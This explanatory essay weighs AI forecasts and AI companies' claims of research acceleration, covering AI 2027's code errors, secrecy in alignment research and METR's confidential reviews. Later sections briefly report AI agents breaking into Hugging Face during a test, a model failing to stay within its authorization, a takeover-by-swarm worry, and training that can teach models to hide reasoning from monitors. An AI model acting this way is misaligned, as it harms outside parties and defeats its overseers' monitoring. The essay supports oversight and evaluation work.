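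Goldman answered the problem of luck by noting that many expert questions have far more than two possible answers. A doctor who picks an effective medicine out of tens of thousands probably didn't guess. Likewise, a forecaster who correctly describes a particular result in advance should get more credit than one who correctly says that progress will continue. Goldman also argued that once a few people have proved themselves, novices can extend some trust to people they have trained or recommended. A forecaster with a strong public record would therefore be a good candidate for arbiter, even if she had no secrets of her own.

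However, a good record on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Eclipses follow well-understood laws, and a doctor soon finds out whether a treatment has worked. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements, or even than chance. Forecasts of AGI are probably closer to those judgements than to astronomy, so listeners should look for a good record before assuming that expertise helps.

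Even years of good forecasts, if a researcher published her reasons for them, don't show how well she does when nobody can correct her, because critics may have helped by finding mistakes in her reasoning. To judge her unexplained warnings, a listener would need to know how many of them had come true. That would take a good many warnings, and a warning that AGI is near can come true only once.

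## Whether published reasoning gets corrected and hidden reasoning does not

Sceptics of unexplained warnings often argue that secrecy keeps mistakes from being corrected. There is good evidence about what open criticism can do, because Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published its AI 2027 scenario in April 2025, along with the forecasting model behind it and the code. There is less evidence about secrecy, and the fullest account is a 2023 essay by Beren Millidge, who had watched alignment researchers keep ideas from one another.

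In AI 2027, an imaginary company called OpenBrain automates its own programming in March 2027 and builds superintelligence over the rest of the year. At the launch, Kokotajlo and Lifland called themselves highly uncertain and hoped the story would "rhyme with reality enough to help us all prepare for what's ahead". Lifland, who ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, later told the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that he and his colleagues had found no good scenarios that tried to play events all the way through. He and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median forecasts were later.

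### How the model worked

The model forecast when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods began with METR's measurements of time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. In early 2025, the best system the forecasters counted could do 15-minute tasks 80% of the time.

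The forecasters then estimated how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose ten years of work, while his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half. They also estimated how quickly the horizon would double and how much AI would speed up AI research along the way. The program ran the forecast many times, drawing most of the uncertain numbers from a range each time, and counted how often each date came up. With Lifland's estimates, half the runs had a superhuman coder by August 2027. The second method added time for several other obstacles, such as working on large and messy codebases, and gave December 2028.

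### Two faults

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. One target was a growth curve to which Lifland had given a weight of 45%. On this curve, the first doubling of the time horizon took 4.5 months and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The total for all future doublings, however many there are, is

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

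The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months. Ten doublings turn 15 minutes into 256 hours, or about Jurkovic's month and a half. At a steady 4.5 months each they would take 45 months, but on this curve they take about 29. Lifland's ten years of work is some 80 times longer than Jurkovic's threshold, yet the curve gets there only about eight months later. (These figures leave out any help from AI in doing the research.)

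Titotal pointed out that the 45-month limit does not depend on the starting horizon. Someone on Reddit had replaced the 15-minute starting horizon with 15 nanoseconds, and the most common date in the results was still mid-2026. The forecasters had also treated the 10% as if they knew it exactly, although it was among the most important numbers in the model.

The other fault was in how the model handled AI's help with research. It assumed that AI was already making research go 1.1 times as fast as it would without AI, and that a superhuman coder would make it go 8.5 times as fast. The program had to fill in the values between. Halfway through, it used the geometric mean of the two figures:

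√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06.

Lifland had meant to apply this only to the gain, the part above 1:

√(0.1 × 7.5) + 1 = 1.87.

Titotal noticed a problem by running the model backwards. For 2022, it gave a speed multiplier of about 0.6, which would mean AI tools had slowed research by 40%. But Jurkovic had estimated in the write-up that the tools of 2022 to 2024 made progress 3–30% faster. Titotal blamed a badly chosen equation, but Lifland found that the code did not do what he had intended. Fixing it moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by nine months.

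### What the forecasters conceded

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied within days and again at length in December 2025, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They had promised to pay people who found mistakes, and gave $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. The corrections, together with a few improvements Lifland and Kokotajlo made themselves, moved the simpler method's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

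They admitted that they would have caught the research bug themselves if they had run the model backwards before publishing it. Hundreds of people had commented on the scenario beforehand, but they may not have read the code. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another outsider who ran the code recalls distrusting the accelerating curve and setting its probability to roughly zero, but missing several of the problems that titotal described.

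Even titotal did not find the cause of one mistake. The forecasters had circulated a graph that was supposed to show each doubling of the time horizon getting 15% easier. Titotal complained that the model had not produced this graph, and noticed that the doublings were not spaced as they should be. Months later, the forecasters discovered that the spacing was wrong because they had applied the 15% to doublings of the horizon's logarithm instead of the horizon itself. By then Kokotajlo and Alexander had both cited the graph when new test results seemed to fit it. The forecasters apologized, but added that those results would have looked like stronger evidence for early dates if compared with a typical run of the model.

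Titotal also had to make a correction. He or she had accused the AI 2027 forecasters of leaving one estimate out of their write-up, but withdrew the accusation after they pointed to where it was. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz joked that posting a long wrong answer on the internet is how you get critiques this thoughtful.

They kept the accelerating curve and argued that someone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because a weaker system belongs to an earlier and slower part of the curve. This is a good answer to the nanosecond example. They also argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have no upper limit on its horizon, so growth must eventually outpace any ordinary exponential. They now thought 45% had been too low.

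Titotal doubted that longer tasks would get easier for AI, since there are far fewer examples of year-long projects to learn from than of short ones. Past data could not settle this, because METR had measured only 11 systems and titotal drew two accelerating curves that fitted them about equally well. One curve's time horizon reached infinity by 2030, while the other's was a few months. Publishing the reasoning had shown where the two sides disagreed, but both still had to rely on judgement.

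### How the forecasts changed

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the project leaders' views by date. It defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
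| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland attributed his change in July 2025 partly to the corrections and partly to a METR study, which found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. His later move to 2035 followed early results from a replacement model, which the AI Futures Project released on 31 December 2025.

In February 2026, he and Kokotajlo scored their predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), and found that progress on the things they could measure had gone at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew 1.04 times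 as fast as in a typical run of the model that matched the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the faulty graph, so readers who relied on the graph would have thought progress was well behind schedule.

The forecasters averaged these results by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, a more flattering figure than the one they reported. AI's effect on the speed of research scored especially badly. Answering a question at Second Thoughts, one of the forecasters said this was mostly because they had revised their estimate of how large the effect had been at the start. The AI Futures Project said it had made the original estimate before METR's study came out.

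By August 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead had raised their estimate of the pace to 70–90% of the scenario's and moved their forecasts slightly earlier (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Part of the rise may come from dropping the old benchmark predictions from mid-2025, when the SWE-bench score had been disappointing. Readers can see this only because the forecasters published both gradings and mentioned the change.

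The update calculated that at 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would take over programming in mid-2027. That milestone is a little easier than a superhuman coder, but the date is much closer to the uncorrected model's forecast of August 2027 than to the corrected model's November 2029. Fixing the code made the model reflect Lifland's beliefs more accurately, but it may not have made the forecast more accurate.

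### Guesses in the open

Readers still could not check parts of the model after it was published. Nobody had seen a superhuman coder, so nobody could measure the time horizon it would need. The second method also looked more empirical than it was. Its write-up showed a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but the program used dates that the forecasters had chosen after considering the curve. They agreed that they had not made this clear enough, and left RE-Bench out of the new model.

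Titotal worried that the forecast's many graphs and appendices made guesswork look rigorous, and that people were basing life decisions on it. An unexplained warning has the advantage that people are unlikely to mistake it for a calculation. Lifland at first hesitated to add a disclaimer because some readers might then dismiss the model entirely, though he wondered whether this was motivated reasoning. The forecast now includes a note that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

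In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Lifland argued that people cannot avoid relying on such judgements. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about when AGI will arrive, even if only that it is too far away to matter. She might think there is a 10% chance that it arrives before she graduates and decide to go anyway. He thought that intuition combined with a model was better than intuition alone. He and Kokotajlo also defended the model's complexity, arguing that if they left out a factor they considered important, they would still adjust their forecast for it in their heads, where readers would find it harder to see.

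The new model illustrates his point. Its developers now said that forecasts based on time horizons had "huge weaknesses", including uncertainty about the threshold and the dispute over accelerating growth. They preferred to estimate how much faster AI makes programmers at AI companies and to assume that this gain keeps doubling. Kokotajlo's central guesses were that programmers already worked twice as fast, that the gain doubled every five months, and that AI could replace them once it made them 20 times as fast. The gain over normal speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and points to spring 2028.

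A reader who disagrees can redo the calculation with a different starting figure. A figure of 1.04, which Kokotajlo regarded as roughly the lowest plausible, gives about 44 months, or spring 2030. A figure of 4, the average that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey, gives about 13 months, or autumn 2027. The reader still doesn't know which figure is right, but she can see how much the forecast date depends on it. She could not have worked this out if Kokotajlo had said only that he had private reasons to expect automated programming by 2028.

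Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, programming speed and company revenue had all given him nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because he chose the main estimates for all three. The update says its authors may have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed their existing views. They tried to choose the numbers before looking at the results, but Lifland had already seen the output of a simplified model when he set his figures for programming speed.

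Publishing a guess doesn't guarantee that anyone will correct it soon. Alexander's review of Cotra's 2020 report, which a reader quoted under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that her largest error was assuming that algorithms improved by about 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%. She had said she was least sure of this estimate. A critic had rightly complained that her complicated model depended on a few such guesses, but he had concentrated on a different one. Correcting Cotra's mistake made her forecast earlier, whereas correcting Lifland's made his later.

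### Millidge's account of secrecy

Beren Millidge entered alignment research fairly convinced that people should keep dangerous ideas secret, but changed his mind after seeing how this worked in practice. He wrote that he had many times heard people describe an idea as extremely hazardous because it might greatly advance AI. When they later told him the idea, he realized that researchers had published it years earlier, with very mixed evidence that it worked.

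He thought the secrecy helped cause this. A person who believes her idea is too dangerous to pursue has little reason to spend days looking for earlier versions of it, and her friends can't tell her that it is old if they haven't heard it. She is also unlikely to test it, since she wants to avoid experiments that make AI more capable. She may then conclude that dangerous ideas are easy to come by. Open research contributes to the problem too, because academics rarely publish failures. An idea that looks unexplored may be one that several doctoral students tried and abandoned.

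The status gained from withholding ideas made people even less likely to find out that they were wrong. A researcher who claimed to have a dangerous idea seemed both brilliant and responsible, and nobody could show that she was exaggerating. Millidge compared this, in what he admitted was a highly uncharitable analogy, to a party of socialist intellectuals who all say they have ideas for billion-dollar companies but are too principled to start them.

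He saw access to secret projects become a mark of rank inside organizations. Researchers who could not tell colleagues what they were working on lost the chance to talk through problems, and some people hesitated to pass on papers that were already public. He also warned that leaders could avoid questions by saying the reasons for a decision were too dangerous to share, or use secrecy rules against whistleblowers. He presented these abuses as possibilities and did not describe a specific case.

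Millidge doubted that a small group of trusted insiders could replace open criticism. The insiders would have too many ideas to assess, and most useful insights would come from outside the group. He pointed out that Einstein was a patent clerk who could have discovered little if a few elite professors had kept the physics of the day to themselves. Readers who discussed the essay suggested Claude Shannon as a counterexample, since he worked out the central results of information theory largely on his own. If one person can change a field that much, keeping a single secret may occasionally be worthwhile.

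Millidge allowed for this. Anyone who finds a completely new technique that makes training 100 times faster should generally not share it, he wrote. For other ideas, he wanted strong experimental evidence of four things before anyone claimed a hazard:

1. The idea advances AI by more than a typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.
2. It works on real systems at scale.
3. The field does not already know about it.
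4. It would do nothing for safety.

These conditions would exclude most untested ideas, including a hunch that techniques X and Y would fit together. But few people outside the big AI companies can afford to test an idea at scale. So under Millidge's rule, the organizations best able to justify secrecy would often also profit from it.

His essay is one participant's testimony, and it is better evidence of the habits he describes than of how often secret ideas are worthless. He named no people or projects and did not say how many ideas he had judged. He could assess only the secrets that people told him, and they may have been more willing to share the harmless ones.

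### Why nobody can compare the error rates

Outsiders can list the known mistakes in AI 2027 because its forecasters published their code and then wrote about what had gone wrong, but they can't make such a list for a private forecast. A group that reports no errors may have made none, fixed them quietly, or never noticed them. Judging forecasters by their number of known mistakes would therefore make the more open ones look less competent.

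AI 2027 was also unusual in attracting a huge audience and offering money to its critics. Most published forecasts get far less attention and may contain as many undiscovered errors as private ones. MIRI's closed research largely failed, and outsiders cannot tell whether criticism would have saved it.

The case does support the narrower claim that publishing code can help outsiders find mistakes. The forecasters overlooked the bug in the research speed-up, and an outsider with the code exposed its effects within about two months. Had the code stayed private, someone inside the project would have had to think of running the model backwards. Secrecy excludes outsiders who might do this, though not necessarily every critic. METR, for example, found a counting error in a report by Anthropic. But an arbiter who saw only a summary of Lifland's reasoning would probably have missed his bug, because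 the mistake was in the code.

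## What outsiders can check when AI companies say research is speeding up

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both said that their models were speeding up their own research. If better models help build even better ones, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, forecasts that extend past trends may put AGI too late. But most of the evidence is inside the companies. Titotal found a problem in Lifland's code by running it, but outsiders usually have no code they can run to check the companies' figures.

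### Claude's share of the work

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its AI model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision. The share had been under 1% in February. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings.

Self-grading could inflate Claude's share, but the February figure limits how much of the rise this can explain. If the rater had regularly given Claude credit for work that people led, its February figure would have been well above 1%, because people led almost everything then. The rise could still be misleading if Anthropic changed the rater between measurements, or if researchers now share tasks with Claude in ways that make it hard to tell who led. Independent raters could test this on a few hundred of the same tasks, but they would need Anthropic's confidential records.

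Without the records, outsiders can only extrapolate. For example, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, with near full automation plausible by the end of that year. Mowshowitz quotes his comment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The projected share of research that Claude will lead in early 2027 depends heavily on the curve used. A straight line through 1% and 26% adds 25 percentage points every six months and reaches 51% in February 2027. But new technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the odds grow by a constant factor in each period. The odds rose from about 0.01 to 0.35, a factor of 35, and another six months at that rate would bring them to about 12, or a share of 92%.

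Progress does not necessarily speed up in proportion to the share of code that AI writes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more code, human review became the constraint. Anthropic called this an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that the slowest remaining part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest.

The law may also explain a startling number from Anthropic's staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated in October that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Suppose they were right about 55% of the company's research work and AI did nothing for the other 45%. The time needed for the whole would fall to

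0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12 = 0.496

of what it was, so research would go only about twice as fast.

The estimates may well have been wrong. They came partly from informal Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence because staff had answered with little effort and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

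### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had set a deadline for the intern in October 2025, along with a target of March 2028 for a more capable automated researcher.

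A dated prediction is much better than a vague one, but OpenAI judged its own prediction. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) observed that the company set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and published the result.

OpenAI published a good deal about how its researchers work. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000. Agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautioned that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The unit also makes the number sound larger than it is. A workday here means eight hours, so 3.1 workdays is about 25 hours, roughly what a single agent would log if left running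 around the clock.

OpenAI had an AI system classify whether agents completed the tasks researchers gave them, and found that success rates generally rose from January to July. The analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Those tasks are also shorter than the ones in OpenAI's definition of an intern, which take a few days.

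Success rates can also rise without improvement in the agents, because researchers learn which tasks to delegate and how to explain them. This is hard to separate from progress in the models. Sorting the tasks by length helps only a little, since researchers can pick easier tasks of the same length. Similarly, the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but OpenAI noted that researchers also had much more computing power.

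OpenAI cautioned that overall progress would probably grow more slowly than its usage figures, and said that people still chose the research priorities. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

No outsider can repeat these measurements, because they depend on OpenAI's internal logs. But OpenAI sorted the agents' work using a published list of research activities from Epoch AI, an institute that studies AI trends. Other companies could apply the same list to their own logs, which would at least let readers compare the results. OpenAI could also make its 2028 target easier to check by stating now which tasks an automated researcher must complete and asking someone outside the company to grade the results.

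### Tests from outside

Kirgis and colleagues tested research agents without relying on any company's logs. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026, they gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished NeurIPS papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the results in both cases studied. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results.

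These failures fit the companies' descriptions quite well. OpenAI does not claim that agents choose good research directions, and Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people. An agent that does all the engineering could save a researcher weeks even if she discards its conclusions.

Two cases are also too few to give a success rate. Agents that could satisfy the authors half the time would still fail both attempts 25% of the time, and agents that could do it 70% of the time would fail both 9% of the time. The authors may have been strict judges, since they had already answered the questions in their own way. But outsiders can repeat this test on newer models as long as they keep finding questions whose answers are unpublished, since a model may have seen a published answer in training.

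The writer Ramez Naam used the companies' own charts in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. That reading is hard to reconcile with the rising success rates in OpenAI's announcement, unless the tasks differed or the researchers had become better at choosing what to delegate. A company that says research is accelerating should be able to explain why some of its own measurements don't show it.

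Public evidence also leaves out unreleased models, so even someone who studies it carefully can reach the wrong conclusion about the rate of progress. Mowshowitz, who thinks the acceleration is real, concedes that people looking only at released models could argue that the rate had not changed, apart from a one-time jump with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. He says this argument fails once unreleased models are included. By his account, Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

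### How much is "drastically faster"?

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building AI. He linked to accounts by OpenAI and Anthropic but did not quantify "drastically", so readers could not tell what would have proved him wrong.

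His other main worry was more specific. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, which means by some point between March and September 2027, a more capable swarm of this kind could take over the whole internet. If none has tried by then, both he and his critics will be able to say they were right, because he was talking about what a swarm *could* do.

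Anthropic gave estimates of the acceleration elsewhere, but they were not all consistent. In its public risk report in August, it said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version of the report, which METR had read. The central estimate in the private version was a speedup of just under 2 times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2.

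In September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with a system card, a document that describes a model's abilities and risks. The company reported no sustained twofold speed-up that it could attribute to AI, but according to Mowshowitz, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave an estimate of about 1.7 times.

On 5 November, METR published its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after working with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The evidence METR could publish centres on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number.

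| Estimate | Speed compared with earlier progress |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Below 2 |
| Anthropic's private risk report, August | Just below 2, possibly above |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 |
| METR, from Anthropic's benchmark index, November | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |

Anthropic's August figure was for AI's effect on research, whereas METR's 1.9 covers faster progress from any cause. METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. By simple division, that is 0.72 of the 0.9 gain, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic could therefore truthfully say in September that AI had not doubled its speed, even if its models were improving about twice as fast as before.

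METR's estimate supports the direction of Amodei's claim and his view that AI was the main cause, but it doesn't confirm his date. METR measured from October 2025 and thought other causes probably played a large part late that year, with AI contributing more over time. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

The size of the acceleration remains very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been understated, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. It also warned that the index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

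Outsiders can collect the benchmark scores of released models and fit their own trend, but they can't include the three recent unreleased models that METR analyzed, which finished training between July and October. If Anthropic releases those models, outsiders could run the same benchmarks to check the scores, although companies often change a model before release. Rerunning the benchmarks would not test the 80% figure, which depends on what happened inside the company.

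Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that an exact account of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would give others a "roadmap" for going faster. Observers could only guess whether an idea Sutskever withheld was valuable, dangerous or both. McCandlish gave both reasons, but readers still can't tell which applies to each redaction. He promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of its progress.

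Mowshowitz asked why so many people were surprised by METR's report, when people inside the companies had been telling everyone that what they knew was alarming. Those warnings turned out to be informative, at least about the acceleration. But many listeners had no good way to tell them from advertising, and waiting for METR's report after Amodei's essay meant a delay of less than eight weeks. METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration either, which makes its estimate more persuasive.

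### Staff who warned

In July 2026, before Amodei talked about pacing, AI company staff published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". He linked to a website of the same name when he described the goal of his plan.

A few days before his essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) quotes his warning that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Joe Benton, a safety researcher who left around the same time, said companies were racing to build machines much smarter than people while "underinvesting in safety".

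Outsiders can check part of what Coxon said from public information. OpenAI has set a date for an automated AI researcher, so it clearly means to automate its research, although it says it does not yet know how to do this safely all the way. It is harder for outsiders to check how close the companies are. Coxon had seen evidence about this that the public had not, but his warning was about where the companies were going and gave no date that outsiders could check.

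Benton's complaint about safety spending would be easier to test. A company could publish the share of its researchers and computing power that it devotes to safety, and a rival would learn almost nothing from this about how to build a better model. These figures would be confidential, but hardly the kind of trade secret that Saunders thought employees should protect. Former employees are often still bound by confidentiality agreements, so a general word like "underinvesting" may be as much as they can safely say. A company can define safety work broadly, so readers would also need to know what the company counted.

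NDTV reported that Coxon left before his equity vested. If he gave up a substantial sum, that is good evidence that he was sincere but weaker evidence that he was right.

Coxon, Benton and Amodei may all have relied on the same evidence inside Anthropic, so listeners can't assume they are three independent sources on how quickly AI is improving. Their agreement is still some evidence, because Coxon and Benton had no obvious reason to make Anthropic look good and both criticized what AI companies were doing. A researcher who thought his employer was exaggerating its progress could have said so when he left.

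### What the companies gain and lose

People have often accused Amodei of raising alarm for profit. He wrote that Anthropic had argued for regulation even when this brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (bending the rules in one's own favour). Quartz wrote that a long essay he published in January read partly as a "positioning statement". In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Saanya Ojha rejected the charge that he was stoking fear to protect his market position. She saw him as someone who felt obliged to describe what he expected.

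Alarm could help Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, because a company whose AI speeds up the development of its next AI is attractive to investors. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out the tension between the share sale and Anthropic's call to slow down. When METR's report came out, Anthropic was planning the offering for later that month, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* described it as possibly the largest ever.

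Anthropic promised to take only one of the three steps in Amodei's plan by itself, which was to admit outside evaluators. Amodei was not asking it to stop while other companies continued. He argued that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". An agreement that slows everyone equally does the leading companies little commercial harm, and it may protect them from rivals who would otherwise catch up. He proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November.

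Rules can protect large companies because small ones struggle to pay for lawyers and audits. This argument is weaker when a law applies only to the largest developers, as the main duties in California's SB 53 do. Amodei also wanted governments to require evaluators at frontier companies, so the burden would fall on Anthropic and its closest competitors. These companies might still prefer a national law they had helped to write.

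Critics of the warnings have interests too. Jensen Huang disagreed with the call for a slowdown, and Nvidia, the company he heads, would sell fewer chips to AI developers if one happened. Huang's interest in chip sales and Amodei's in the stock offering don't make either of them wrong.

Actions that cost a company money are better evidence of what its leaders believe than public warnings are. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do. OpenAI gave up revenue from the model, at least for a while, and gave its competitors time to catch up. A company that wanted only to sound impressive could have issued a warning and released the model anyway.

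However, OpenAI had more ordinary reasons to wait. Its agents had broken into another company in July, and a second scandal could have been very expensive. Customers are unlikely to want an agent that ignores its instructions. The decision suggests that OpenAI took its test results seriously, but it is hardly evidence about when AGI will arrive. It also left the public with less to check, since outsiders can't test an unreleased model.

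Holding back one model may also set a company back less than it appears to. In August, OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.1, because of its possible hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allotted to Astra-class models for one kind of training fell by 59.2%. The allotment for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up about 85% of the loss. This works out to a fall of only about 2% in the total. OpenAI itself pointed this out, and said that talks about slowing AI should cover what happens to the computing power that controls free up. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules on the same weekend as the research intern announcement.

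In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the August report that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL, METR also judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration of research. This does not fit the simple explanation that Anthropic was hyping its progress, because a company that only wanted to excite investors would have been tempted to exaggerate the acceleration.

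But Anthropic also had an interest in reporting a lower number. Its safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and Cotra, who now works at METR, thought after reading the November report that the company had already crossed it. Investors may like to hear that progress has doubled, but admitting to crossing the threshold would invite harder questions about Anthropic's safeguards. Outsiders can't tell whether this affected the wording in August. Still, a reader who assumed the company was exaggerating and discounted its public figure would have moved further from its private estimate.

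## What reviewers with confidential access have found

In the summer of 2025, more than a year before it published its November 2026 report on Anthropic's pace, METR began a series of reviews of AI companies' confidential evidence. It examined material the public could not see and then told the public how good that evidence was, which is close to the role Taylor imagined for Carol. Most of the reviews concern a company's claim that a model is safe, not a claim that AGI is near, but in both cases readers can't inspect all of the company's reasons.

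### A checklist of assurances

A test can make a model look safer than it is if the tester doesn't know how its developer trained it. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, it therefore gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

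METR used a similar checklist that autumn for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued in the pilot report that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. One item on the checklist was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability. Another was that Anthropic was not withholding anything else researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model could be. METR published the items but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

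METR had only the company's word for those answers, so it looked for ways to check them. It asked Anthropic to let Anthropic employees read the answers, and it arranged to interview staff who had not seen them. This is a clever design because someone who knows better could read a false answer or talk to METR. But METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though one employee may not know about everything on the list.

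Asking for details was more productive. Anthropic had indicated on the checklist that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to keep suspicious thoughts out of the text that people monitor. When METR asked for more information, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

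METR had no direct way to verify some information, including Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into its newer models. It acknowledged that it had assumed good faith for many of Anthropic's claims, and that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the passages it planned to remove. METR considered how much Anthropic was removing, whether its stated reasons were right, whether it had weighed them fairly against the public's interest in knowing, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements. The redactions were fairly small and covered matters such as how Anthropic filters its training data. METR found them justified on balance and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, which readers couldn't have checked from the published text alone.

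The redactions included details about how the models differed from earlier ones. These details had affected METR's judgement, so METR recommended that Anthropic summarize them. The final public version described the kind of evidence METR had seen but left out the figures.

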